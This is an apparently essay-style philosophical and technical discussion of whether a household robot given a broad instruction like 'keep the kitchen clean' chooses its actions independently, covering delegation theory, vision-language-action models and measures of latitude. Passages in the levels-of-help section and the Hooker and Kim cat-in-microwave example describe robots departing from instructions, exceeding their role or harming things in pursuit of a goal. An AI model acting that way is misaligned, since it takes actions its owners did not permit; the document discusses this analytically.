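# Whether a robot given a general instruction chooses its actions independently

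## Two robots and two meanings of autonomy

In robotics, autonomy means a machine's ability to do its work without a person guiding it. In moral and political philosophy, it means a person's capacity to govern themselves by their own principles. Whether a robot acts independently can depend on which meaning is intended. The two meanings are most easily confused when an instruction is broad, because it seems to leave many decisions to the robot, which makes it easy to describe the robot as choosing for itself.

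Two imaginary household robots have the same arm, cameras and software, and differ only in their instructions. Their owner tells the cup robot to "carry this cup from the table to the sink" and the kitchen robot to "keep the kitchen clean", then leaves the room.

Both robots work from an instruction that a person gave them, and the kitchen robot's longer list of jobs might only mean more work. But the kitchen robot looks more independent because its owner cannot predict what it will do on a given day. It has to detect spills, tell a dirty pan from one still in use, work out whether the floor comes before the dishes, and start again each morning without a new instruction. The cup robot's owner can predict nearly everything it will do, since its only job is to put one cup in the sink. A visitor who sees the kitchen robot wiping the counter, and learns that nobody ordered the wiping, will probably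 say that the robot decided to do it, but would hesitate to say that the cup robot decided to carry the cup.

### Agents, instructions, plans and goals

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) report in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that, outside their field, "agent" most commonly means just a system that takes action. Both robots meet that definition. Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition of an autonomous agent, quoted by Hooker and Kim (2019) in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, is stricter. It requires the agent to sense its environment and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Much of the dispute is about whether a clean kitchen is the robot's own agenda or its owner's.

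An instruction is a message in which a person tells a robot what to do. A narrow instruction, such as the cup robot's, names a particular action or a small, fully described result. A general instruction names a broad or abstract result and leaves the actions to the robot. The difference is one of degree, and it exists even in factories. The standards body ISO (2025), in its draft robotics vocabulary, distinguishes pose-to-pose control, where the programmer specifies only the positions the robot must pass through, from continuous path control, where the programmer can also specify the route between them.

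A plan is a set of steps that should lead to the result. The cup robot might plan to drive to the table, grasp the cup, drive to the sink, and lower the cup. Plans often include conditions. Hooker and Kim use the term "action plan" for a decision of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", such as a person's decision to cross the street if the bus stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. Much of the kitchen robot's planning would take this form, such as "if the counter is wet and nobody is using it, wipe it".

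Plans change more readily than goals. A goal is the state of affairs that the robot's actions work towards. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* describes a goal as an internal state that coordinates an agent's behaviour even while circumstances, decisions and plans change. If the cup slips from the gripper, the cup robot needs a new plan, but its goal is still to get the cup to the sink. Goals also lead to further goals. In the same paper's example, putting out a fire means deciding how to reach it, how to attack it and what equipment to take.

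Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. A final goal is what the agent ultimately aims to achieve, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. For the cup robot, getting the cup into the sink is the final goal and gripping the handle is instrumental. The kitchen robot may carry the same cup along the same route, so that film of the two arms would not reveal any difference, but its final goal is a clean kitchen, and getting the cup into the sink is instrumental.

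Engineers commonly represent a final goal by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. As Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, explains, the function specifies how outcomes compare in value and so implicitly picks out the goal, which is the outcome with the highest value. For the cup robot a crude version will do. Let the utility U be 1 if the cup reaches the sink unbroken and 0 if it does not. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, found by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

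EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

If a short route past the dog gets the cup there safely 90% of the time and a longer route does so 99% of the time, their expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.99, so the robot takes the longer route. It would do so even if that route took an hour, because this utility function doesn't include time.

It is much harder to write such a function for the kitchen. Somebody has to decide how to weigh crumbs against grease, and a spotless kitchen today against a tolerable one all week, and how much it matters that the family can still cook there. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, points to a conceptual gap between a fixed, measurable quantity and the more abstract thing people usually mean by a goal. "Keep the kitchen clean" is a goal in the abstract sense. So the general instruction may leave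 more to the robot or more to the engineer who picks the numbers, and we can't tell which from the instruction alone.

### What roboticists mean by autonomy

ISO (2021) defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The word "intended" presupposes that somebody has already decided what the task is. ISO's definition of a robot also requires a degree of autonomy, and its draft revision lists a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. By this standard, both household machines have some autonomy, whatever their instructions.

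Researchers use the word in much the same way. Kim, Anthis and Sebo reviewed 500 papers from four leading human-robot interaction venues. Of these, 238 used "autonomous" only as a label for a robot, and another 235 stated or implied a definition. In 178 of those 235, about three quarters, the word meant that the robot runs with no human operator involved, or with one involved only to some degree. Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy and give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that covers its assigned area without help. The review covers one research community, so its findings can't be generalized to all of AI. By this definition, the two robots are equally autonomous, because their owner has left the room in both cases.

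Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, defines autonomy more carefully, as always relative to another agent. One agent is autonomous from another to the degree that it pursues its goals without the other's input. A robot could therefore be highly autonomous from its owner but hardly autonomous from its manufacturer. The definition still assumes that the agent already has goals.

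Totschnig observes that when engineers call a self-driving car autonomous, they mean that it can choose the appropriate action by itself in the many situations it meets. They judge what is appropriate by a purpose they take as fixed, which is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. Autonomy in this sense is only the ability to "carry out the given general instructions in concrete situations". The kitchen robot very nearly fits this description. Totschnig finds the notion "oddly weak" from a philosophical point of view, since a machine can be fully autonomous in this sense without any say over its purpose.

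Hooker and Kim also quote a 1995 definition by Luck and d'Inverno that sounds much stronger, in which autonomous agents have goals "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". Such wording needs to be checked against the model behind it. A 2004 paper by Witkowski and Stathis requires an autonomous agent to set and maintain its own agenda of goals, but Totschnig finds that their model gives the agent a ready-made ordering of preferences that ultimately determines which goals it chooses. A kitchen robot that adds "descale the kettle" to its own list of jobs would fit this pattern.

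### What philosophers mean by autonomy

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, it became prominent in ancient Greece as a term for self-governing city-states, and writers of the time rarely applied it to persons. A provincial governor who administers the capital's laws for years without a visit from the capital has much of what roboticists call autonomy, but lacks the autonomy of a city that makes its own laws.

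Immanuel Kant applied the idea of autonomy to the will rather than the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows. To use reasons to choose our actions, we must understand ourselves as free, meaning that nothing external to our will stands in the way. But a free will still needs a law to guide its decisions, and that law can come only from an act of the will itself. Because its content cannot come from the senses, desire or any other contingent feature of the person's situation, the law must be universal. This leads to the first formulation of Kant's Categorical Imperative, that we must act only on maxims, or personal rules of action, that we can consistently will as a universal law. Autonomy is this act of imposing the moral law on oneself. Some scholars doubt this reading of Kant, the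 encyclopedia notes, but later writers on machines have borrowed its outline.

Hooker and Kim use "autonomy" in the Kantian sense, in which an autonomous choice must have a rational basis. They imagine a child who answers "5" to the sum 2 + 2 and boasts that this is his autonomous choice, and they argue that he has misunderstood the word. Lying for convenience also lacks a rational basis, they argue, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies and the liar would no longer have a reason to lie. They conclude that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. They distinguish such a machine from one that is merely independent of human control, such as a caregiver robot that finds its own means to an assigned goal and puts the owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner.

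Much philosophical writing uses a less demanding idea of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes moral autonomy, which is Kant's concern, from personal autonomy, which a person can have in any part of life and which requires both competence and desires that are in some sense the person's own. Totschnig invokes Kant, but his definition is broader than imposing the moral law on oneself. It covers deciding on either a goal or a principle, and his examples of a fully autonomous agent are one that decides by itself to pursue knowledge and one that decides by itself to pursue justice. This broader meaning is also more useful for the two robots, because we don't have to decide whether Kant was right about morality before asking whether a machine sets its own goals.

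### One scale or two subjects

Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, reached a similar conclusion fifteen years before Totschnig. He traces how robotics developed a technical sense of autonomy, performing tasks independently, while philosophers went on analysing the capacity to choose one's own goals. In his view, this difference rules out any straightforward debate between the two camps about the autonomy of machines and organisms. A roboticist who calls the kitchen robot autonomous and a philosopher who denies it may agree on every fact about the robot.

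Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) argue that engineers use "autonomy" to describe what a machine does, whereas in human life the word has normative weight. Anyone who misses this difference and applies the human meaning to robots ends up ascribing human values, and perhaps responsibility, to a machine because of a technical description.

Other writers put the two senses on a single scale. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls the ability to choose means to externally defined goals weak autonomy and the ability to set one's own goals and values strong autonomy, and treats them as regions of a continuous spectrum. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. He borrows three measures from the philosopher Margaret Boden, none of which is the breadth of the system's task: how far experience has shaped the mechanisms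 that direct a system's behaviour, how far those mechanisms organise themselves, and how far the system can reflect on and modify them.

If both camps are describing one scale of autonomy, each broader instruction, from the cup to the dishes to the whole kitchen, may move the robot slightly closer to self-government. If Haselager is right that they are discussing different capacities, there is no reason to expect this. The kitchen robot could go on to manage the house and the street without getting any closer to choosing its own goals.

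### Taking the question apart

Whether the kitchen robot chooses its actions independently is therefore several questions. Some concern the instruction, such as how much more "keep the kitchen clean" leaves for the robot to decide than "carry this cup to the sink" does, and whether a broader goal always leaves more. Kim, Anthis and Sebo have a similar category, non-deterministic autonomy, which is the degree to which a robot's behaviour is still unspecified when it starts to run. They contrast a robot programmed to go "forward 1m, turn left" with one programmed to "navigate to goal". Only 18 of the 235 papers that defined autonomy used the word in this way, and Kim and colleagues admit that it remains unclear how to measure it.

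Supervision can vary while the instruction stays the same. An owner could approve every wipe the kitchen robot makes, or leave the cup robot alone all afternoon. Permission is also separate, since a robot may be able to throw out the leftovers but not have the owner's permission.

The owner supplied the kitchen robot's goal, but people also take on goals from parents and employers and come to hold them as their own, so the goal's origin may not settle whose it is. Haselager treats ownership of a goal as a problem of autonomy in its own right and looks to the body for an answer. Another question is whether the robot could ever give up cleanliness for something else. Totschnig argues against the view, held by most writers on the long-term future of AI, that a rational agent would never change its final goal.

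Finally, "choose" may be the wrong word. So far it has meant only that the robot's software selects one of several possible actions, and a sceptic will object that the robot chooses nothing if its program determines the selection. But Müller points out that we credit human beings with free will while assuming that the goals they set have causes too. The sceptic therefore needs a further argument to show that a robot does not really choose when its program determines what it does.

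## What a general instruction leaves to the robot

### Open and closed delegation

A person who gives a robot an instruction delegates a task to it. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), set out a theory of what one agent delegates to another. In their account, a client delegates to a contractor when the client needs or would like the contractor to do something and includes that action in its own plan. If the owner plans to cook at six, for example, the robot's cleaning is part of that plan.

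They represent the task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that results from it. Someone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and someone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, possibly without knowing which. The cup robot's owner names both the action, carrying, and the result, a cup in the sink. The kitchen robot's owner names only the result, so the task includes actions that nobody has listed.

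Delegation is closed when the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to execute one or more elementary actions. It is open when the specification is incomplete because the client names a complex or abstract action, or only a result. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat these as two extremes, with any degree of specification possible between them.

A client can also leave open when to act. "Carry this cup to the sink" normally means now, but "Mop the floor if it needs it" leaves the robot to judge whether and when to mop. Their formula for such instructions is "if it is the case, do x", where the contractor has to establish whether and when the case has arisen. "Mop the floor if the moisture sensor reads above 40%" is much less open, because the owner has stated the condition in full. Even then, they add in a note, the contractor keeps some discretion, since testing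 a condition can be a complex action that needs its own plan. "Keep the kitchen clean" is open in both respects, because the owner has specified neither the actions nor when to do them.

When an owner delegates a task openly, without giving a plan, the robot has to search for a plan, apply it, and sometimes decide between alternatives. After a party, for example, it might have to find out whether there is a clean cloth, and decide whether to clear the glasses before wiping or wipe around them. Falcone and Castelfranchi call searching, planning and deciding meta-actions, because they are actions about other actions, and argue that nobody can delegate an action openly without delegating some of these too. The robot's discretion consists of the decisions about the task that its owner has left to it. This discretion doesn't require the robot to want anything for itself, and Falcone and Castelfranchi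 deliberately leave the agent's own goals out of their analysis.

People may give general instructions because they are busy or lack the skill to say how a task should be done. But often they have no alternative, because the plan depends on local, up-to-date information they don't have. For example, a list of every wipe written at breakfast would be useless by the afternoon, because the owner can't know what the children will spill at lunch.

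A contractor's autonomy also has sources other than openness. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that it grows as the client delegates more decisions, and as the client stops checking the results or leaves the checking to the contractor. The later paper *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) accordingly lists autonomy in delegation, discretion and control autonomy separately.

### What the cup robot has to settle

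The instruction "Carry this cup to the sink" is almost, but not fully, closed delegation. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, delegating actions to an autonomous agent always requires some openness, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its actions while performing them.

The cup robot has to make many more decisions than that, none of which its owner mentioned. It must decide where to grip the cup and how hard, which side of the table to leave by, and how fast to move with an inch of coffee in the cup. At the sink, it may have to decide whether to empty the cup before lowering it in, and where to put it if a frying pan is in the way. If the cup turns out to be cracked, the robot must decide whether to carry it anyway, carry it differently, or leave it on the table.

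In *Types of Verbal Interaction With Instructable Robots* (1987), Crangle, Suppes and Michalowski discussed a robotic aid they were developing for people with physical disabilities, which took commands in English. They observed that a command such as "Pick up the cup and put it on the saucer" specifies a result but not the process. Most ordinary language works this way, and some processes can't be put into words at all, such as the exact path a person will take across a room. The path is therefore not part of what the command means, and a robot that takes a different path has not disobeyed.

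But the robot can't take just any path. If it spills the contents or knocks over a chair on the way, the owner will think it carried out the request badly. Crangle and colleagues say that a command carries *ceteris paribus* conditions, which are unstated requirements that other things stay in order. These depend on the situation, so nobody can list them beforehand. A robot that has learned to lift a cup by its handle will need to grasp a cup without one by the rim. It may tilt an empty cup to get it through a narrow gap, but not a full one.

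A programmer might try to fill such gaps with defaults, such as looking for a handle and moving at a speed that is safe for most liquids. Crangle and colleagues accept that any robot will have some defaults but reject them as a general solution. The programmer would have to anticipate everything important, and making a robot override a default at the right moment is technically hard. They wanted the robot to refine its understanding through learning and correction.

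Spelling out the steps still leaves some choices open. In one example, a user teaches a robot to rearrange a room by telling it to approach a table while avoiding a chair, go round to the other side, and then move set distances west and north. The user assumes that the robot will pass to the east of the chair, without noticing that the instructions leave this open. If the robot starts slightly further west than expected, it passes to the west of the chair and ends up in the wrong place, so the measured steps that follow no longer work. A factory arm that replays a recorded path is perhaps the closest a robot comes to having no choices left open, and it can work only because engineers keep its surroundings fixed.

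### One task, three levels of detail

The owner's wording also determines how much of the task the robot must break down itself. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) studied this at Brown University in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*. They used a simulation called Cleanup World, in which a robot moves between coloured rooms and can push a chair from one to another. Their planning hierarchy had three levels. At the lowest, the robot takes single steps north, south, east or west. At the middle level, it moves itself or the chair between rooms and doors. The highest level includes only rooms.

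Online volunteers watched videos of ten tasks and wrote the command they would have given, keeping to a fine, medium or coarse level of detail. This produced 3,047 usable commands, of which 1,309 were fine, 872 medium and 866 coarse. Brown University's *Research makes robots better at following spoken instructions* (2017) gives "Take the chair to the blue room" as an example of a coarse command. One volunteer's fine command began "Take five steps north, turn right, take two more steps".

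A neural network had to infer a command's level of detail and its goal from the words alone. The goal took the form of a reward function, which the planning software uses to determine when the task is complete. The best network identified the level correctly 95.91% of the time and the goal 80.46% of the time. Networks trained on one level did poorly on distant ones. A network trained only on coarse commands identified the right goal for 87.91% of new coarse commands but only 14.19% of fine ones. One trained only on fine commands did so for 77.67% of fine commands and 23.26% of coarse ones.

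Arumugam and colleagues also timed how long the robot took to start moving, using only commands that the network had interpreted correctly. They compared a planner that used the hierarchy with one that planned only in single steps. In an enlarged version of the simulation, the hierarchical planner responded within a second on 90% of tasks, while the other took more than 20 seconds on half of them. The advantage was smaller in the original world, where the hierarchical planner was at least twice as fast in over half of cases but slower in 23%. The hierarchical planner also had a rule of thumb about distance that the other lacked, so the hierarchy does not account for the whole gain.

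These results are old and come from a very simple world, but the study's design is useful here because volunteers at all three levels described the same videos. A general and a narrow instruction can call for the same behaviour and differ only in who breaks it down into steps. The volunteer who counted out the steps broke the task down herself, while the one who asked for the chair in the blue room left that to the software. Even then, the software chose among subtasks that engineers had already built into the hierarchy.

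A detailed instruction can specify the steps almost completely and still leave their purpose open. Some volunteers, asked for fine detail, told the robot to go south, west and north without mentioning the chair it was supposed to push. The network confused these commands with the almost identical directions for going to the green room without the chair. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's pairing of action and result, these volunteers had specified the action closely but left the robot to guess the result.

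### How recent robots handle a general command

The robot in Cleanup World had a map, four movements and one chair. Many newer household robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and words into movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2025 survey, notes that many of these models can break a vague command such as "clean the kitchen" into concrete subtasks. *τ0-VLA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a high-level policy determines which subtask is appropriate at the moment and a low-level policy determines how to execute it.

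Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that does both jobs. When a person tells the robot to "place the dishes in the sink", the model first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements. With the symbols slightly simplified, its structure is

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

where ℓ is the person's instruction, o is what the robot senses, s is the subtask and a is the movements. The last factor is the probability of choosing a subtask given the instruction, and the one before it is the probability of making certain movements given the subtask. The person's instruction appears only in the last factor. Once the model has produced "pick up the cup", the movements depend on that phrase and on what the robot senses, and no longer on whether anyone asked for a clean kitchen.

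If the kitchen robot worked this way, it would in effect keep giving itself instructions like the one the cup robot was given. Both robots would then have the same freedom in how they grip, lift and steer. Because its original instruction is general, the kitchen robot would also select which specific instructions to give itself.

The robot chose its subtasks fairly well. In three real homes absent from the training data, it consistently succeeded at tasks that mostly took two to five minutes, with ten trials of each. In another comparison, the model did better when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them. Black and colleagues also report that it was easily distracted and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. But people had taught it how to choose. They labelled the subtasks in its training recordings, and experts talked robots through chores one step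 at a time. When the researchers removed these spoken instructions, which made up only about 11% of the relevant high-level examples, performance fell significantly. In one of their kitchen demonstrations, a person had already divided the cleaning into closing the cabinets, putting items in a drawer, wiping a spill and putting the dishes in the sink.

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, gave a later model from the same company a memory so that it could clean a whole kitchen, a task lasting up to fifteen minutes. The robot put food in the fridge, wiped the counters, washed dishes with soap and stood them in a rack. It kept a short written summary of what it had done and a video memory of recent events. Without the video memory, it could lose track of how long it had been wiping a surface and never move on. With the video memory and training on human corrections, it could change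 its grip after failing to pick up a chopstick. Each trial was a single clean-up that began with a command, and Torne and colleagues leave memory that spans weeks or months to future work. Their tests therefore do not cover a standing instruction to *keep* the kitchen clean, which would require the robot to decide for itself when to act.

Owners can also complete an instruction while the robot is carrying it out. *Hi Robot* (2025) presents a system that accepts remarks such as "that's not trash" in the middle of a task. The speaker had not thought to define trash beforehand, and perhaps could not have. Crangle and colleagues hoped for something similar in 1987, although they also wanted the robot to remember the correction next time.

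A general instruction can leave many decisions to a robot that makes them badly. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) introduces a benchmark of long household tasks with free-form instructions. The benchmark leaves out the physical handling of objects to test planning alone. Even the top models achieved only 59% of the goals and completed 16% of the tasks in full.

### Doing more, or something else, than the owner asked

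A robot with discretion can also depart from its owner's explicit instructions. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help, according to how the contractor's action compares with the task the client delegated. Suppose the owner, who is about to cook, tells a robot to wipe the counter with the blue cloth.

| Level | What the contractor does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client delegated | The robot wipes the counter with the blue cloth. |
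| Overhelp | More than the client delegated, within the client's plan | It wipes the counter with the blue cloth, then wipes the stove, which the owner was going to do next. |
| Critical help | Achieves the result that the client wanted but changes the action or plan | It finds that the blue cloth is greasy and uses a clean sponge. |
| Critical overhelp | Goes further and also changes the action or plan | It uses the sponge and wipes the stove as well. |
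| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the client overlooked, instead of completing the task | It sees water dripping into a socket, leaves the counter and switches off the power. |

The same action can count as a different level of help depending on the instruction. Using a sponge is critical help if the owner asked for the blue cloth, but literal help if the owner only asked for a clean kitchen. If the cup robot finds that the cup is cracked and throws it away, it has abandoned its task for something the owner cares about more. For the kitchen robot, throwing away a broken cup may be part of the task. The breadth of an instruction is therefore a poor guide to how much initiative a robot showed, since departing from a narrow instruction may take more initiative than following a general one.

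Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less quickly and passively "obedient" it is, and the more likely it is to produce something other than exactly what the client expected. They support this with reasoning, not measurements. They also describe how an agent's initiative can go wrong. The contractor may interfere with another part of the client's plan, as when the robot puts away a bowl that the owner needs next. The client may know that the contractor's improvement won't have the effect the contractor expects. Or the contractor may exceed its role, which is more a problem of permission than of competence.

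A general instruction changes how a robot might surprise its owner. An owner who says "keep the kitchen clean" has fewer expectations about which cloths and sponges the robot will use, but probably has firm ones about what counts as clean.

### Commander's intent

Armies have long dealt with the same problem among people. To work out what robots would need, Holder (2017) looks at how soldiers share intentions in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. The "commander's intent" is a short statement in a mission's orders that gives the purpose, the key tasks and the conditions for success. Subordinates two levels down should be able to remember it and adapt their plans to it when circumstances change, which the Army calls "disciplined initiative". For example, a captain who is ordered to cross a particular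 bridge and finds it destroyed can look for another crossing if the purpose was to reach the far bank.

Such statements are harder to follow than they seem. In a field experiment by Shattuck, which Holder describes, battalion commanders wrote orders that included their intent, and company commanders wrote their own orders from these. The company commanders then received two reports of changed circumstances. In one, events had blocked their specific mission but not its larger purpose. In the other, they had finished easily and early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged only 17 of the 32 responses to match their intent, and six of those were not very good matches. How long the two officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some pairs disagreed about what basic terms such as "delay" meant.

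Thirty-two cases is a small sample, and the people who judged the responses had also written the intent. Still, these were trained officers with a common doctrine and language, and about half of them did something their superior had not wanted. This supports Falcone and Castelfranchi's trade-off and suggests that the difficulty doesn't come only from the limitations of machines.

Better wording helps to some extent. Holder cites an experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared statements prescribing particular courses of action with statements of priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. Explicit priorities improved both shared interpretation and adaptability. By analogy, instead of listing chores, the kitchen robot's owner might do better to say that food left out matters more than crumbs.

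Holder concludes that a statement of intent alone is not enough for soldiers or robots. Soldiers fill it out with the rest of their orders, doctrine and years of shared experience, and people who share less background have to say more. In 2017, Holder expected that engineers would have to code the background a robot needed as rules. Newer models get some of it from their training data instead. When Black and colleagues trained π0.5 without general web data, the model was significantly worse at choosing subtasks.

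### A difference of degree

Holder also sorts the ways of tasking a robot into seven types. The example for the first, "Carry this object from point A to point B", is almost exactly the cup robot's instruction, and Holder notes that even here the robot has some flexibility in working out its path. The second and third types add ambiguous references, such as "behind the parked car", and conditions on how the task is done, such as going somewhere undetected. From the fourth type on, the robot has to derive its tasks from a higher-level goal. In the seventh, it pursues an end state without regular human input, much as the kitchen robot does while its owner is out.

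Holder thinks only the fourth type and above really test whether a robot can act on a person's intent, because the lower types don't involve enough ambiguity and flexibility. This might seem to mark a difference in kind between robots that decide only how to do something and robots that also decide what to do.

The line between "how" and "what" depends on the level of description. Closing the gripper is part of how the cup robot carries the cup, but an engineer testing the hand could give "close the gripper" as an instruction. A mid-level command in Cleanup World is general compared with a list of single steps but narrow compared with "take the chair to the blue room". The difference in how much of the plan narrow and general instructions leave unspecified is therefore one of degree.

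A difference in kind is more likely to lie in how each robot knows when to act. The cup robot's task ends when the cup is in the sink, but the kitchen robot's task has no such end, and it has to detect for itself when there is something to do. There are intermediate cases here too. An owner can say "wash up at eight", "wash up after dinner", "wash up when the sink is full" or "wash up when it needs doing", and each leaves slightly more for the robot to judge than the one before.

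An instruction can give a robot discretion over at least two things, how to act and when to act, and it can leave one mostly open while fixing the other. "Give each plant exactly 200 millilitres of water when you think it needs it" leaves the timing open and very little else. "Make something for dinner at seven" fixes the time but leaves the choice of meal open. "Keep the kitchen clean" gives a robot more discretion over both how and when to act than "carry this cup to the sink" does. It also lets the robot decide how clean is clean enough, unless the owner has said.

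## Whether the scope of a goal measures freedom to choose

"Keep the kitchen clean" has a wider scope than "carry this cup to the sink". It covers more of the house, more kinds of task and a longer time, and it gives the robot more discretion. So it is tempting to measure a robot's independence by the breadth of its goal. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. An agent's autonomy is the share of decisions that the agent settles and its instructor does not.
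2. A broader goal settles fewer decisions in advance.
3. The agent settles whatever the instructor leaves unsettled.

If all three are true, a broader goal means more autonomy, and the kitchen robot is freer than the cup robot.

### Why scope looks like a good measure

The idea that autonomy is a share in decision-making comes from research on software agents. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, attributes it to Barber and colleagues. In their view, an agent is completely autonomous when it manages the whole decision process, partially autonomous when it shares the process with other agents, and heteronomous, or ruled by others, when it takes no part. People judge each other similarly. A cook asked for "something nice for dinner" has more freedom to choose than one given a recipe.

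The roboticists Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022) write in *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* that the level of autonomy a robot requires becomes more complex as the range of its decisions widens. They quote a US Defense Science Board definition under which an autonomous system must be able to work out several possible ways of reaching its goals and pick one without help. The kitchen robot has to compose and select among many courses of action.

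Another argument doesn't depend on any particular definition of freedom. Suppose that carrying the cup to the sink is one of the kitchen robot's chores. The kitchen robot then faces every decision that the cup robot faces, and it must also decide whether to move the cup before or after it deals with the pans. It seems to have all of the cup robot's freedom and more. The two robots are otherwise identical, so any difference in their freedom must come from their instructions.

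The Defense Science Board's definition concerns a capability, so it helps the argument less than it first appears to. A robot that can run a kitchen keeps that ability when its owner asks only for a cup, and a broad goal does not make a bad planner good. The two robots have the same software, so they have the same capability to compose and select. If scope makes a difference, it must be to which decisions each robot gets to make.

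### Counting acceptable behaviours

A broader goal can greatly increase the number of acceptable behaviours, as an invented example shows. Suppose the cup robot can take any of 3 routes and use either of 2 grips, and its owner would be happy with any combination. It then has 3 × 2 = 6 acceptable behaviours. Suppose the kitchen robot has 5 chores, which it can do in any order, and 6 ways to do each one. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders and 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of ways, so it has 120 × 7,776 = 933,120 acceptable behaviours.

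An instruction's latitude is the range of behaviours that are acceptable under it. Bits, the unit of information theory, are a convenient way to measure this range. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed.

Cup robot: log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits

Kitchen robot: log₂ 933,120 ≈ 19.8 bits

The kitchen robot has more latitude, but most of it comes from having more work to do. Each of its five chores contributes 2.6 bits, the same as carrying the cup, for a total of 12.9. The other 6.9 bits come from being free to choose the order of the chores.

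Narrow instructions alone could give a robot even more latitude. If the owner tells the cup robot to carry eight numbered cups to the sink, one at a time and in order, the robot has 6⁸ = 1,679,616 acceptable behaviours, or 20.7 bits. That is more than the kitchen robot has, even though the owner has named every cup and fixed the order, yet few people would call the cup robot freer than the kitchen robot.

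The count also depends on how finely an observer distinguishes behaviours, so neither instruction has a single correct number of bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The action is the same if we consider only which page is visible afterwards, but different if we include what the reader feels and sees while turning it. Suppose the cup robot's route has three stretches and it can drive each at any of 100 speeds. If we count each combination of speeds as a separate behaviour, its 6 behaviours become 6 × 100³ = 6 million, or 22.5 bits. The kitchen robot would gain even more if we counted its speeds too, so its count may remain higher as long as we treat both robots alike.

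### Broad goals that leave little open

If the owner asks the kitchen robot to do its five chores "in the least time", and exactly one of the 933,120 plans is the fastest, the robot's latitude falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The scope of its goal is unchanged, since it still has the same chores in the same kitchen.

The robot's job has also become harder, because it now has to find the best plan instead of using the first acceptable one it finds. Testing every plan at 1,000 a second would take more than fifteen minutes, although good planning software would probably find a shortcut.

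The robot has as much discretion as before, because the owner has left it every decision about order and method, but it has no latitude, because only one set of decisions is now correct. An accountant who works out a client's tax bill is in much the same position. The client leaves all the work to the accountant, who may have to make many difficult judgements about how to do it, but neither of them can choose the total.

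A broad goal can also leave fewer results open because it covers more. If a kitchen has ten objects, and each can end the day either in its proper place or out of it, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible results. A goal about the cup alone fixes where one object ends up and leaves 512 results, or 9 bits. A goal about the whole kitchen fixes all ten and leaves one result, or 0 bits.

In practice, the cup robot's owner would not accept most of those 512 results, because the owner expects it to leave everything else alone. This is one of the unstated conditions that Crangle and colleagues found in ordinary commands. These conditions, rather than its narrow stated goal, therefore limit the cup robot.

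The same example undermines the claim that the kitchen robot has all of the cup robot's freedom and more. Suppose the kitchen robot has just mopped, and two of the three routes to the sink would leave wheel marks on the wet floor. That leaves it one route and two grips, or 1 bit of latitude in how it carries the cup. A cup robot whose owner doesn't mind the marks still has 2.6 bits. The kitchen robot has less freedom in this chore because it has to consider its other chores.

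Chess is the reverse case, because its narrow goal requires many decisions. "Win this game" covers one board and one kind of task for a few hours, and the rules define what counts as winning. Yet a player may have to choose forty or more moves, and White has 20 legal options for the first. The number of options can also change on every turn while the goal stays the same. Klyubin and his co-authors describe a breakthrough in strategy for the board game Othello, when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves available to a player in a given situation. Other things being equal, players should seek more of it.

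Some instructions also give a robot a lot of latitude but require almost no thought. A robot told to wander around the house all day can do so in countless ways without planning any of them.

| Instruction | Scope | Latitude | Problem-solving required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry this cup to the sink | Narrow | 2.6 bits | A little |
| Carry these eight cups to the sink in order | Narrow | 20.7 bits | A little |
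| Do the five kitchen chores | Broad | 19.8 bits | Some |
| Do the five kitchen chores in the least time | Broad | 0 bits | A lot |
| Find the only winning move in a hard chess puzzle | Narrow | 0 bits | A lot |
| Wander around the house all day | Broad | Enormous | Almost none |

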